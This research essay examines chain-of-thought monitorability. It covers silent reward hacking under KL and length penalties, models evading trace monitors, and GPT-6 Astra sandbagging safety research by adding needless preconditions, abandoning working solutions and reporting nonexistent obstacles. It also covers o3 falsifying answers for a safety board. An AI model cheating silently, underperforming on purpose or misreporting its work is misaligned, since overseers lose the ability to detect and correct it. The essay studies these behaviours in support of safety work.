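The first cause is that the same weights produce both the trace and the explanation. To make "detector" less likely in an explanation, training changes weights that also make it likely in a trace. The model could learn to avoid the word only in explanations, but the reward doesn't require this.

The second cause would remain even if the trace and the explanation came from different weights. Suppose every answer to the detector puzzle is right and gets a reward of 1, minus 0.5 if the explanation contains the word. Half of the traces use the word. The explanation contains it 80% of the time after those traces and 20% of the time after the others. Traces with the word then average a reward of 0.6, and traces without it average 0.9. The group average is 0.75, so tokens in traces with the word get an average credit of −0.15, and tokens in traces without it get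 +0.15. Training makes the word rarer in traces only because using it there makes it more likely to appear in the explanation.

To address the first cause, lukemarks and colleagues tried using two models, a "mind" that writes the trace and a "face" that writes the output. This sometimes kept the word "detector" in the traces, but the results varied a lot between runs. This may be because the mind still received more reward for traces that led the face to avoid the word.

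They left remedies for the second cause to later work. One option is to change which part of the reward applies to the trace. The usual update is

(r_task + r_style) · (g_trace + g_answer)

where r_task is the reward for solving the task, r_style is the penalty on the output's wording, and each g is the change in the weights that would make that text more likely. The alternative is

r_task · g_trace + (r_task + r_style) · g_answer

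so that the penalty no longer affects the credit for the trace. In the example above, every trace led to a right answer, so every trace would get the same credit whether or not it used the word. On its own, this doesn't solve the problem of shared weights, because the penalised answers still change the weights that write the traces. A developer would need both remedies.

It is uncertain how far the results generalise. Rohin Shah, commenting on the note, points out that the cheat takes little or no reasoning and that each model trained on a single task, so it could learn habits very specific to that task. When Shah asked how hard the researchers had to search for the effect, they replied that the two word penalties were the first they tried, although they went through several prompts for the judge before the penalty on outputs worked properly. The effect is therefore easy to produce in small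 experiments, at least for cheats that a model can carry out without writing a plan.

### Silent cheating under a KL penalty

The KL penalty, which also helps to keep traces readable, can discourage a model from admitting that it is cheating. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual estimate of the charge for each token:

charge ≈ β · (log p(token) − log p_ref(token))

Here β is the weight of the penalty, p is the trained model's probability for the token, and p_ref is the reference model's. The task reward usually arrives once, at the end, but the penalty applies throughout the text.

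In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute reported an effect they hadn't been looking for in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained open-weight models on very hard programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. For example, a program could exit before the tests ran. In the prompt, they described the loopholes, told the model not to use them, and stressed that its reasoning must match its output. The model earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for putting the trace between the right markers.

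The Olmo models learned to cheat with or without the penalty. Their traces tended to discuss the cheat when there was no penalty (β = 0), but with β = 0.02 the models much more often worked on an honest solution in the trace and then submitted a cheat. The researchers did not claim that the penalty caused this difference, because they had compared only a couple of pairs of runs.

They later repeated the comparison on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with three random seeds, and the penalty made the traces less faithful each time. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 often cheated silently even without the penalty, and almost always did with it.

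One possible explanation is that the problems are too hard for the model to solve often, so it earns most of its reward by cheating. The cheats are short and the prompt describes them, so the model can write one without planning it in the trace. A cheat that isn't mentioned in the trace therefore earns the same 4 points as one that is, and the KL penalty can determine which kind training favors.

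The reference model rarely announces a cheat, so an announcement is expensive. An ordinary attempt at the problem costs almost nothing. However, the reference model would also rarely submit a cheat after an honest-looking trace, so the silent model pays more for its code. Suppose the reference model gives the announcement a probability of one in a million, and the cheat a probability of one in two after an announcement and one in 10,000 after an ordinary trace. If the trained model takes one route or the other almost every time, the charges at β = 0.02 are:

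| Route | Charge on the trace | Charge on the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce the cheat, then submit it | 0.276 | 0.014 | 0.290 |
| Write an ordinary trace, then submit the cheat | 0 | 0.184 | 0.184 |

Cheating silently incurs a penalty about 0.11 smaller than announcing the cheat. Both routes earn the same 4 points, so even this small difference favors silence. The result depends on the probabilities, though. If the reference model submitted a cheat after an ordinary trace only once in 100 million attempts, the penalty for silence would be 0.368, and announcing the cheat would be favored instead. A reader who made a similar comparison judged from the researchers' plots that silence probably had the smaller penalty in their runs.

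This can't be the whole explanation. If the penalty applied only to the code, announcing the cheat should incur a smaller penalty, and silent cheating should disappear. When the researchers tried this, the rate of unfaithful traces fell by only about half. Shared weights may account for some of the remainder, since a penalty that keeps the code close to the reference model's may do the same to the trace. The model may also start out writing ordinary traces, and without a penalty on the trace, training puts no particular pressure on them to change.

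Another reader asked whether anyone had checked the automated judge against human labels. The judge was a language model that classified each trace by whether it described the cheat, and it could easily miss an indirect description. This matters for the comparison because the KL penalty favours the reference model's usual wording. Models trained with it might describe their cheats in milder terms, and the judge would count those traces as not mentioning the cheat.

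The effect should also be weaker for cheats that need written reasoning, because a small penalty is unlikely to outweigh the reward for reasoning that leads to the cheat. But models may not need written reasoning to find many loopholes. When the researchers gave three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, several test environments with known loopholes, the models could almost always find a way to cheat without writing any reasoning.

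It is unclear how much of this happens in commercial training. The penalty's weight in these experiments was 20 times the weight DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero, and the leading closed developers don't publish their training methods.

Removing the penalty has a drawback besides the risk to readability. In these experiments, the models that wrote openly about cheating behaved worse on unrelated tests, such as one about framing a colleague. Golechha and colleagues suspect that a model that cheats without reasoning about it has memorised a trick, which affects the rest of its behaviour less. They also restored faithful traces by subtracting half a point whenever the trace and the code didn't match. But this method grades the trace directly, which carries the risks that OpenAI's experiments revealed.

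### Charging for length

A length penalty applies regardless of content, but it discourages some sentences more than others. Sentences that help the model reach the right answer can increase the reward enough to offset the penalty, unlike those that only tell a reader why the model chose an answer.

One common method compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. A correct attempt receives an extra

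w · (0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest))

where w sets the strength of the charge. If the attempts range from 400 to 500 tokens, a 20-token sentence acknowledging a hint costs 0.2w. A 20-token calculation costs the same, but leaving it out may make the answer wrong.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with two others. One cuts off every attempt at a fixed length. The other, called L1, puts a target length in the prompt and penalizes attempts that are longer or shorter. The team trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, then gave them medical questions with a misleading sentence added, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong option.

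Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less on OpenAI's g-mean² measure of monitorability. The exception was L1 with its smallest target, 512 tokens, which lowered all three models' scores by more than 0.2, with Qwen3-4B falling from 0.87 to 0.62. In 40% of the Qwen3-8B responses that followed the misleading sentence, the monitor judged that the trace ignored it, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B mentioned the sentence but presented it as confirmation of a medical argument in 37% of cases, up from 11%. These changes occurred even though no part of the reward concerned medicine, colleagues or admitting influence.

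The drop depended more on how much training had shortened a model's traces than on their final length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after training with a fixed cut-off, yet Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. The prompt also stated the 512-token target, and the same trained Qwen3-4B lost little when the prompt allowed 3,000 tokens. The damage therefore came from the training combined with a prompt that asked for brevity.

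Even heavily shortened traces still revealed some influences. When the influence was the user's own political or personal views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its starting point, although some traces were up to 70% shorter. Acknowledging those views may take only a sentence, and the traces often opened with a summary of them.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured how much a trace helps another model predict answers to related questions:

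gain = (accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the trace and 86% with it, the gain is 30% (6 of a possible 20 points). The study's term for this gain is faithfulness, though it doesn't measure whether a trace reports the factors behind a single answer. The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the trained models answered less consistently. For example, before L1 training, Olmo3-7B based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on blood glucose. Afterwards, it still named glucose as the main factor but followed it much less reliably, and the gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. A length penalty can therefore make a trace less useful for predicting a model's behaviour even when nothing is removed from the trace.

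Other studies of length penalties disagree, partly because they define faithfulness differently. *Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL* reports that shorter traces were more faithful in Qwen3-4B and an Nvidia model. It counted a trace as faithful only if the trace gave the hint as a reason for the answer. An earlier study that found a decline in faithfulness searched for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", a method that counts a trace as faithful even if it mentions the professor's opinion, says the model must think independently and then gives the professor's answer anyway. The stricter definition is closer to what a monitor needs, so the newer finding is a counterexample to the idea that penalising length always hides influences. For the most heavily penalised model, about 59% of the improvement remained after the researchers accounted for its shorter responses, and they couldn't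 explain that remainder.

A length penalty can also change the language of a trace. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a study in which penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, but models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese.

### Reasoning mixed with messages

All of this assumes that one can tell where a trace ends and an answer begins. That was fairly easy when a model wrote one trace followed by one reply. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which blurs the boundary OpenAI has tried to maintain between graded and ungraded text.

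An agent might write to another agent, "I'll change the test so that it passes, and you can submit the code." A model working alone would put this plan in its trace. A developer has good reason to train agents not to send this message, but doing so penalizes text that the agents use to reason. The penalty can also change the agents' private traces, because the same weights produce both traces and messages, and the traces influence which messages the agents send.

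Pachocki lists this as one of three reasons why OpenAI can rely less on monitoring traces. The other two are that models have more control over their reasoning and can do more without a trace. Pachocki doesn't estimate in the essay how much each reason contributes, and no experiment described here isolates the effect of supervised messages.

### A definition that a training log can test

"Outcome-only" usually means that no grader read the traces. A stricter definition has to exclude the indirect routes as well. For each attempt i, let sᵢ be the result of the task check, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each token t in the attempt, let wᵢₜ be the total weight with which training makes that token more or less likely, including every charge and bonus. A stretch of training is outcome-only if it meets three conditions:

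1. The task check gives the same result if someone rewrites the trace, or rewords the answer without changing its substance.
2. Every token in an attempt, whether in the trace, a message or the answer, has the same weight wᵢₜ, and this weight depends only on the results s₁, …, sₙ of the attempts at that problem.
3. Nothing else changes the model's weights during that stretch, such as imitation of example traces or training on preferred answers.

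The first condition rules out graders that read traces and penalties on what answers say. The second rules out KL penalties, length penalties and rewards for varied wording. The second condition applies to both traces and answers because pressure on one can spread to the other. It also rules out dividing a sample's credit by its length, as some programs do, because this penalizes each token of a long wrong attempt less than each token of a short one.

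A developer can check the first condition by swapping traces and rewording answers in a random sample of attempts, then running the task check again. To check the second, the developer can record the results and the token weights, recalculate the weights from the results alone and look for differences. Programs often adjust the weights when a slightly older copy of the model wrote the samples, so the comparison has to allow for this adjustment. Every run also needs a length limit. A limit that cuts off almost no attempts exerts little pressure, so the developer should report how many it cut off.

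R1-Zero, the best-known example of training on answers alone, doesn't meet this definition because its training included a reward for markers and a small KL penalty. The British runs without a KL penalty don't meet it either, because they also rewarded the markers. These departures are probably minor, since a model soon learns to write the markers every time and the reward then stops distinguishing between traces. Outsiders can't tell how large the departures are for many other models. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT*, a review of published training methods, found that many developers of open-weight models don't state how much pressure they put on traces.

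## Whether more capable models need their traces less

Even if a developer meets every condition for outcome-only training and the traces stay in plain English, they could reveal less with each new model. A model that can do more of a task in its activations has less need to write the steps down, and one that can control the wording of its trace could leave out whatever a monitor is looking for. Researchers measure the first ability as no-trace capability and the second as controllability. Both rose sharply in OpenAI's models in 2026, and OpenAI and its critics disagree about why.

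### Answering without a trace

No-trace capability is what a model can do when it must answer without writing a trace. The usual test is to suppress the trace, ask for an immediate answer and count how many answers are right. That count depends on how hard the problems are, so researchers often convert it into a time horizon. This is the length of problem, measured by how long people take to solve it, at which the model is right half the time. One way to estimate it is to fit a curve such as

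P(right) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time people need, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly accuracy falls as problems get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

The UK AI Security Institute measured this horizon for GPT-6 Astra on competition mathematics. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If b is 1, Sol would solve about 26% of ten-minute problems without writing out any reasoning, and Astra would solve about 76%.

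The Institute warned that contamination may have inflated Astra's figure. If some of the problems were in the training data, Astra could have memorized their answers. Recall works as well for long problems as for short ones, so a few memorized answers to long problems could raise the horizon considerably.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough outside estimate of 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide partly because Astra did too well on some existing benchmarks. If the longest problem in a test takes people five minutes and a model solves nearly every problem, the test can't show whether the model's horizon is 20 minutes or two hours.

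Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites another independent test, in which Astra's odds of doing a reasoning task without a trace were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so Astra would succeed about 90% of the time on a task that Fable 5.1 does half the time, and about 49% of the time on one that Fable 5.1 does 10% of the time. The exact size of Astra's lead is uncertain, but all three results suggest it is large.

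No-trace capability is only an indirect sign of monitorability. A high score shows that a model could leave some reasoning out of its trace, but models often write out reasoning they don't need to. The Institute's test also used self-contained mathematics problems, and a horizon for those may not carry over to tasks such as planning a way around a security control.

### Controllability in March 2026

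OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) introduced CoT-Control, a test suite for controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about its own trace. The suite contains over 13,000 tasks from existing benchmarks, each with one added instruction about the trace, such as to avoid certain relevant keywords, use only lowercase or add a given word to every sentence. A model's score is the share of its traces that comply.

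OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and reported scores of 0.1% to 15.4% for current frontier models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a top score of 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI presumably didn't count as current.

The models hadn't misunderstood the instructions. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times in its trace, wrote that this was a mistake, and then used it four more times. When the instructions applied to the final answer, the models followed them 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. One plausible reason for the gap is that developers reward models for following instructions in their answers, while outcome-based training doesn't grade the wording of traces.

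Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their traces, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning reduced it. The score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model fell by more than a factor of ten while it trained on mathematics. The Decoder reports that telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by up to four percentage points. OpenAI concluded that models' control over their traces was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that time, but cautioned that nobody yet understood why it was low.

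Length matters because a longer trace offers more chances to break the instruction. If a model breaks it in a fraction e of sentences, independently each time, a trace of n sentences complies with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

When e is 5%, a ten-sentence trace complies about 60% of the time and a 50-sentence trace about 8%. Training on mathematics often makes traces longer, which may explain some of the OLMo model's decline.

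### The reversal with GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, OpenAI reported much higher scores for Astra. Because length has a strong effect, the company compared traces of similar length, using the science and general-knowledge questions from CoT-Control. The Institute ran its own controllability test.

| Share of traces that followed the instruction | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
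| OpenAI, traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| UK AI Security Institute | not given | 48% | 93% |

The rise appeared in all three of OpenAI's question sets and for all eight types of instruction. Astra's shorter traces don't fully explain it, since the lengths in the first row match. Matching by length may even understate the rise. Astra usually writes less, so its 1,000-token traces probably come from harder problems than GPT-5.5's do, and models have less control on harder problems.

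The formula for sentences shows how a moderate improvement could produce such a jump. If a 1,000-token trace has about 50 sentences, the three scores correspond to breaking the instruction in about 8%, 4% and 1% of sentences. The real failures were less random than this calculation assumes. In one of OpenAI's examples, the instruction was to alternate capital and small letters. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing whether to comply and never did, while Astra wrote a short, correct solution in alternating letters from the first word.

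Another instruction told the models not to think about the question at all. Asked which official had been called the "masked man on the white horse", Astra wrote a trace about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly. Following this instruction takes no-trace capability as well as control, because the model has to find the answer without writing about it, so a rise in no-trace capability can also raise some controllability scores.

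Controllability is an indirect sign of monitorability for other reasons too. Following most of the tested instructions, such as writing in lowercase, would hide nothing from a monitor. The tests also show whether a model can follow a user's open request, not whether it would conceal a plan of its own. Even a model with low controllability may be hard to monitor because, as OpenAI noted in March, direct pressure on traces could make them less informative in other ways.

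### The fall in monitorability

OpenAI also measured Astra's monitorability directly, in tests that did not encourage it to hide anything. At medium reasoning effort, a monitor that read only traces did worse with Astra than with Sol on almost every test. Astra's traces were much shorter than Sol's, and more of them were nearly or completely empty. OpenAI had already found that longer reasoning makes models easier to monitor. When it compared Astra's longer traces with Sol traces of the same length, most of the difference disappeared.

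For example, suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour in long traces and 50% in short ones, whichever model wrote them. If 80% of one model's traces are long, the monitor catches 82% of its misbehaviour. If only 30% of another model's traces are long, the monitor catches 62%. The second model's traces are as easy to monitor as the first's at any given length, but the monitor misses about twice as much of its misbehaviour because more of its traces are short.

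Astra remained harder to monitor even at longer trace lengths on two tests, one using health questions that included a patient's opinion and the other involving destructive actions. OpenAI found that Astra's wording was sometimes more ambiguous than Sol's, but did not treat this as proof of deliberate concealment. The Institute could generally understand Astra's traces, though they were more compressed than those of earlier models and contained more phrases with no clear meaning.

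A monitor that read only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of the improvement was real, because Astra's answers to some health and science questions more often mentioned what had influenced them. In other tests, the improvement appeared only because the monitor had made mistakes about Sol. A monitor that read everything still tended to do worse with Astra.

In tests where the models were told to evade monitoring, Astra did so better than Sol, but it failed to hide long reasoning that a task required. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks a model can do without a trace. Critics object that a trace can help with a harmful task without revealing it. An agent that meant to copy files without permission could work out file sizes and transfer times in its trace, where they would look like routine work, without stating its purpose. So the risk is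 limited in this way only if the incriminating part of the task itself requires written reasoning.

OpenAI's next version did not reverse the decline. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes the company as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring "in some tests". The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes all such results harder to interpret because it may write differently when it isn't being tested. Zvi argues that OpenAI has no apparent plan to fix the problem and that trace monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most. Monitors that see both traces and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

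### General capability and pretraining

When OpenAI released Astra, Tomek Korbak, then a researcher there, attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to changes in architecture or direct pressure on the traces.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data might each affect no-trace capability and controllability. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the study covered OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

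For pretraining, the measure was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σₜ ln p(token t, given everything before it))

OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without a trace. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. If a model gives the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on them is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

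In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation between the two. A natural explanation is that human writing often leaves out the steps between a question and its answer, so a model that predicts the answer well has to do some of those steps internally. Pretraining rewards this directly. For example, if a textbook gives the egg problem and then prints 43, the model predicts the 43 better by doing the arithmetic before the number appears.

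The correlation doesn't prove that perplexity itself is responsible, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer, and their developers usually change several things at once. But the finding is consistent with OpenAI's earlier result that smaller models with longer traces were easier to monitor.

If general capability is the main cause, the problem will be hard to avoid, because developers want better pretraining for other reasons. Critics point out that this makes OpenAI's explanation the most worrying one, since developers can correct a mistake in training but are unlikely to give up a more capable model.

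### Reinforcement learning and training data

The November study also found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, whereas the OLMo result in March had suggested the opposite. An OpenAI researcher has said that Astra's controllability rose during its reinforcement learning.

The two results can both be right, because they came from different kinds of training. The OLMo model trained only on mathematics, where following an instruction about wording earned no reward, so it may have lost a skill it no longer used. OpenAI trains its frontier models on many kinds of task, including long ones in which a model must keep track of several constraints while it reasons, uses tools and writes messages. This practice could plausibly help a model follow instructions in its trace too, even if no grader reads the trace. If so, the amount of reinforcement learning matters less than what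 the tasks reward. Either way, a tenfold fall in one small model is not strong evidence about how a much larger one would respond to longer and more varied training.

OpenAI found that training a new model on text written by earlier models can also increase controllability. If that text includes traces that follow a set style, the new model may learn to write in that style whether or not it helps solve the problem. Developers may also pass on habits this way without noticing, which was one of Redwood Research's concerns about OpenAI's accidental grading.

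Some critics suspect a different source in the training data, the many internet discussions of AI companies reading traces. A model that learned from these might come to write as if someone were always reading. The customer-service experiment by Anwar and colleagues shows that documents about monitoring can have such an effect, although its model was trained on a concentrated set of them, and they also described a threat of shutdown. For Astra, this remains a hypothesis. It could explain why a model leaves things out of its trace, but not why it solves harder mathematics problems without one.

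OpenAI calls no-trace capability and controllability "imperfect proxies" for monitorability, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. One reason for caution, reported by Inc. Russia, is that models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors in some tests. The direct tests of Astra support OpenAI's conclusion more strongly, because monitorability fell as both proxies rose. But these tests compare only two generations of models, and many things changed between the two.

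### Whether capability explains all of it

Critics accept that capability matters but doubt that it explains the whole change. One argues that the change is too large. From Astra's general ability, this critic would have expected a no-trace horizon of about 5 to 9 minutes, far below the 30.9 minutes the Institute measured. Contamination could explain part of the gap. The outside estimate's most likely values, 15 to 40 minutes, are still above the expected range, though its lower limit of 8 minutes falls within it.

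Another argument is that monitorability fell most on tests where written reasoning could count against the model, such as those involving destructive actions. A general gain in ability should shorten traces on harmless tasks too. The two tests on which Astra remained less monitorable at greater lengths partly fit this pattern. But a destructive action may take only one command, and a model may need little reasoning to weigh a patient's opinion. If these tasks need less written work than the others, a more capable model would write down less of its reasoning on them even if it had no tendency to hide incriminating parts.

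Critics also note that Astra's architecture had reportedly changed, which brings in the most disputed of the possible causes.

### Running the same layers more than once

With recurrent depth, also called looping, each token's activations go through some or all of the layers more than once before the model produces the next token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains the method using Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model with 22 layers:

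1. The activations pass through layers 1 to 22.
2. The output of layer 22 goes back into layer 1 instead of producing a token.
3. The activations pass through the same 22 layers again, with the same weights.
4. The model then produces its probabilities for the next token.

The activations go through 44 layers, but the model stores weights for only 22. Looping therefore saves memory, but it needs about as much computation as a model with 44 different layers. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes because a third brought only small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. ByteDance's Ouro model runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192. In some designs, the number of passes varies from token to token, so the model can use more computation where it helps.

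Looping affects monitoring because it lets information return to the lower layers without being written in the trace. Suppose a question asks for the atomic number of the element named after Poland. A model has to find "polonium" and then look up its number, 84. If it finds the name in layer 18 but looks up the number in layer 9, an ordinary model has to write "polonium" before it can use layer 9. A looped model can use layer 9 on its second pass without writing the name. An ordinary model with more layers could also avoid writing the name if one of its later layers could look up the number.

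The argument from serial computation therefore still applies to a looped model, but the limit is higher. For the 60-layer model in the earlier example, a second pass through every layer would raise the limit on operations between tokens from about 4,920 to about 9,840.

Understanding AI reports that Pachocki responded to concerns about Astra by saying that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This means total depth, which counts repeated layers each time they run, so it rules out anything like dozens of passes through a full-sized model. Raschka points out that the statement doesn't confirm that Astra uses looping, since a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit. He still thinks looping is highly likely, but expects that most of Astra's performance comes from better training methods and data.

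Pachocki's statement also leaves open how much deeper Astra is than Sol. If Sol were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra twice as deep, both would be within the stated range, yet Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. Without the figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the rise in no-trace capability came from depth. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a trace, which is compatible with Korbak's September statement if the change in Astra was small. Extra depth less readily explains why Astra is so much better at following instructions about its trace, so looping is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

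The larger worry is about later models, because developers have a reason to use more looping if a little makes a model better and cheaper to run. Each additional pass allows more reasoning between one written token and the next. Korbak was one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. In an open letter quoted by Understanding AI, they argue that companies should not pursue developments that further reduce monitorability while relying on it for safety. OpenAI says it agrees with the worry in principle, and Pachocki says the company has not gone very far in that direction.

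## What a trace can establish about a model's internal states

A reader who finds "Let's hack" in a trace needs separate evidence for each of three conclusions: that a cheat is likely to follow, that writing those words helped produce it, and that the words accurately report how the model came to cheat.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Property that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The trace was part of the computation | The answer changes when an experimenter edits the trace, or removes it | Load-bearing, if removal changes the answer |
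| The trace describes the computation | Separate knowledge of what produced the answer, to compare with the text | Faithful |
| The trace's contents go along with an internal state or a coming action | Counts of how often the two occur together and how often each occurs alone | Monitorable |

Legibility supports none of these claims by itself, although a reader needs it to make use of a description.

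The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, edited a model's reasoning traces to remove or add remarks that the situation was a test. The model acted covertly more often when the researchers removed these remarks and less often when they added them, so the remarks influenced its actions.

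But remarks in a trace that influence an action may not explain it. In one scenario, OpenAI had an early version of o3 fill in a private survey and then give a safety board a copy of its answers. The model sometimes falsified the copy. It speculated in its traces about hidden evaluations and rewards, but the researchers couldn't tell from the traces why it had falsified the copy.

### What a clean trace is worth

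Suppose a model cheats in 20% of its runs and never mentions cheating in an honest run. Let s be the share of cheating runs in which the trace doesn't mention the cheat. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a run with a clean trace involved cheating is

P(cheat | clean trace) = 0.2 · s / (0.2 · s + 0.8)

In Google's small training run with pressure on the traces, s rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The table applies those two values to 10,000 runs.

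| | s = 11.2% | s = 36.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Honest runs, all with clean traces | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Cheating runs with clean traces | 224 | 728 |
| Cheating runs with an admission | 1,776 | 1,272 |
| Chance of cheating after a clean trace | 2.7% | 8.3% |
| Chance of cheating after an admission | 100% | 100% |

An admission proves cheating in both columns because only cheating runs contain one, although the second column has fewer admissions. A clean trace is much weaker evidence against cheating when s is higher. It cuts the chance of cheating from 20% to 2.7% with the lower s, but only to 8.3% with the higher one. If every cheat were silent, the chance would stay at 20%.

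The calculation also assumes that the reader never overlooks an admission, that the model cheats equally often in both cases, and that Google's figures apply to the runs in question. The last assumption is the hardest to check, because measuring s requires a way of finding cheats that doesn't rely on the trace. The value of s will also vary between tasks, since short cheats are easier to leave out of a trace than ones that need a written plan.

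Relaxing the assumption about honest runs makes little difference when cheating is common. If 1% of honest traces mention cheating, perhaps because the model considers it and decides against it, an admission still means a 96% chance of cheating in the first column and 94% in the second. But if only one run in 1,000 involves cheating, those figures fall to about 8% and 6%. Most apparent admissions are then false alarms, so an admission of something rare and serious is a reason to investigate the action itself.

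Reading more clean traces may not help either, because if a model always leaves a certain kind of reasoning out of its traces, a thousand clean ones are hardly better evidence than one.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Checking whether a description of a computation is accurate requires knowing what the computation was. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) on Anthropic's interpretability team worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024, did a simple sum. They built an approximate copy of the model out of components that respond to recognisable things, such as a number ending in 9, and traced which components contributed to the answer.

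"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found that the model used two parallel routes to compute 36 + 59. One added approximate values, something near 36 and something near 60, to get a total near 92. The other added only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a number ending in 5. Together, the two results gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it gave the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. This method is valid, but the researchers found a different one inside the model.

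They suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and to add through whatever weight changes improved its predictions. Neither process required the explanation to match the method. The same could be true when a model explains why it refused a request or abandoned a piece of code.

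The model wrote its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have been part of the computation that produced 95. A reasoning trace could be part of that computation because it comes before the answer. If the model had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" and then used the 15, the trace would have correctly shown the written steps, but not how the model got from 6 + 9 to 15. Even a faithful trace can leave out what happens between written steps.

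The evidence about the internal routes is also limited. Lindsey and colleagues' method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Their copy reproduces the real model imperfectly, and even the successful cases cover only a small fraction of what the model does. The real model might therefore also do something like carrying in a part they didn't map.

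The researchers tested their account by intervening in the real model. The component for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in other contexts, including academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It could do this by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing the component with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the model uses the component to find the last digit, at least in that citation. The model's own explanation, that it carries the 1, doesn't mention this step.

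### Astra's underperformance on safety research

If a model describes one method of addition but uses another, the mismatch is harmless when both give the same answer, 95. In autumn 2026, OpenAI reported a more serious case, in which GPT-6 Astra did less work on some tasks than on others and its traces mostly contained no decision to do so.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI first noticed the problem on 20 August. Some of its researchers had found that Astra added unnecessary preconditions to safety work, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. A project on evaluating sabotage by models stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model.

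OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Graders used criteria that Astra couldn't see. Astra met about 10% of them on the safety versions and 16% on the capabilities versions, while GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both. OpenAI recalculated Astra's gap several times, leaving out more of the attempts each time.

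| Attempts included | Gap in criteria met |
|---|---|
| All | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without traces that state an intention to withhold help covertly | 4.7 |
| Also without traces that express even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

A monitor that flagged stated decisions to hold back would have accounted for only 0.3 of the 5 points that remained after the refusals. Flagging ethical doubt would have worked much better, since leaving out the traces that expressed it removed nearly 4 more points. The doubts therefore help predict underperformance, even though most of the traces that contain them don't describe it.

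This doesn't establish that the doubts caused the underperformance. Astra may have expressed doubt mainly in attempts where the safety framing was most noticeable, and the framing could have affected its work in some other way. Leaving out those attempts would then shrink the gap even if writing down the doubt had no effect. A more direct test would be to remove the doubt from a trace, let Astra continue, and see whether it completed more of the task.

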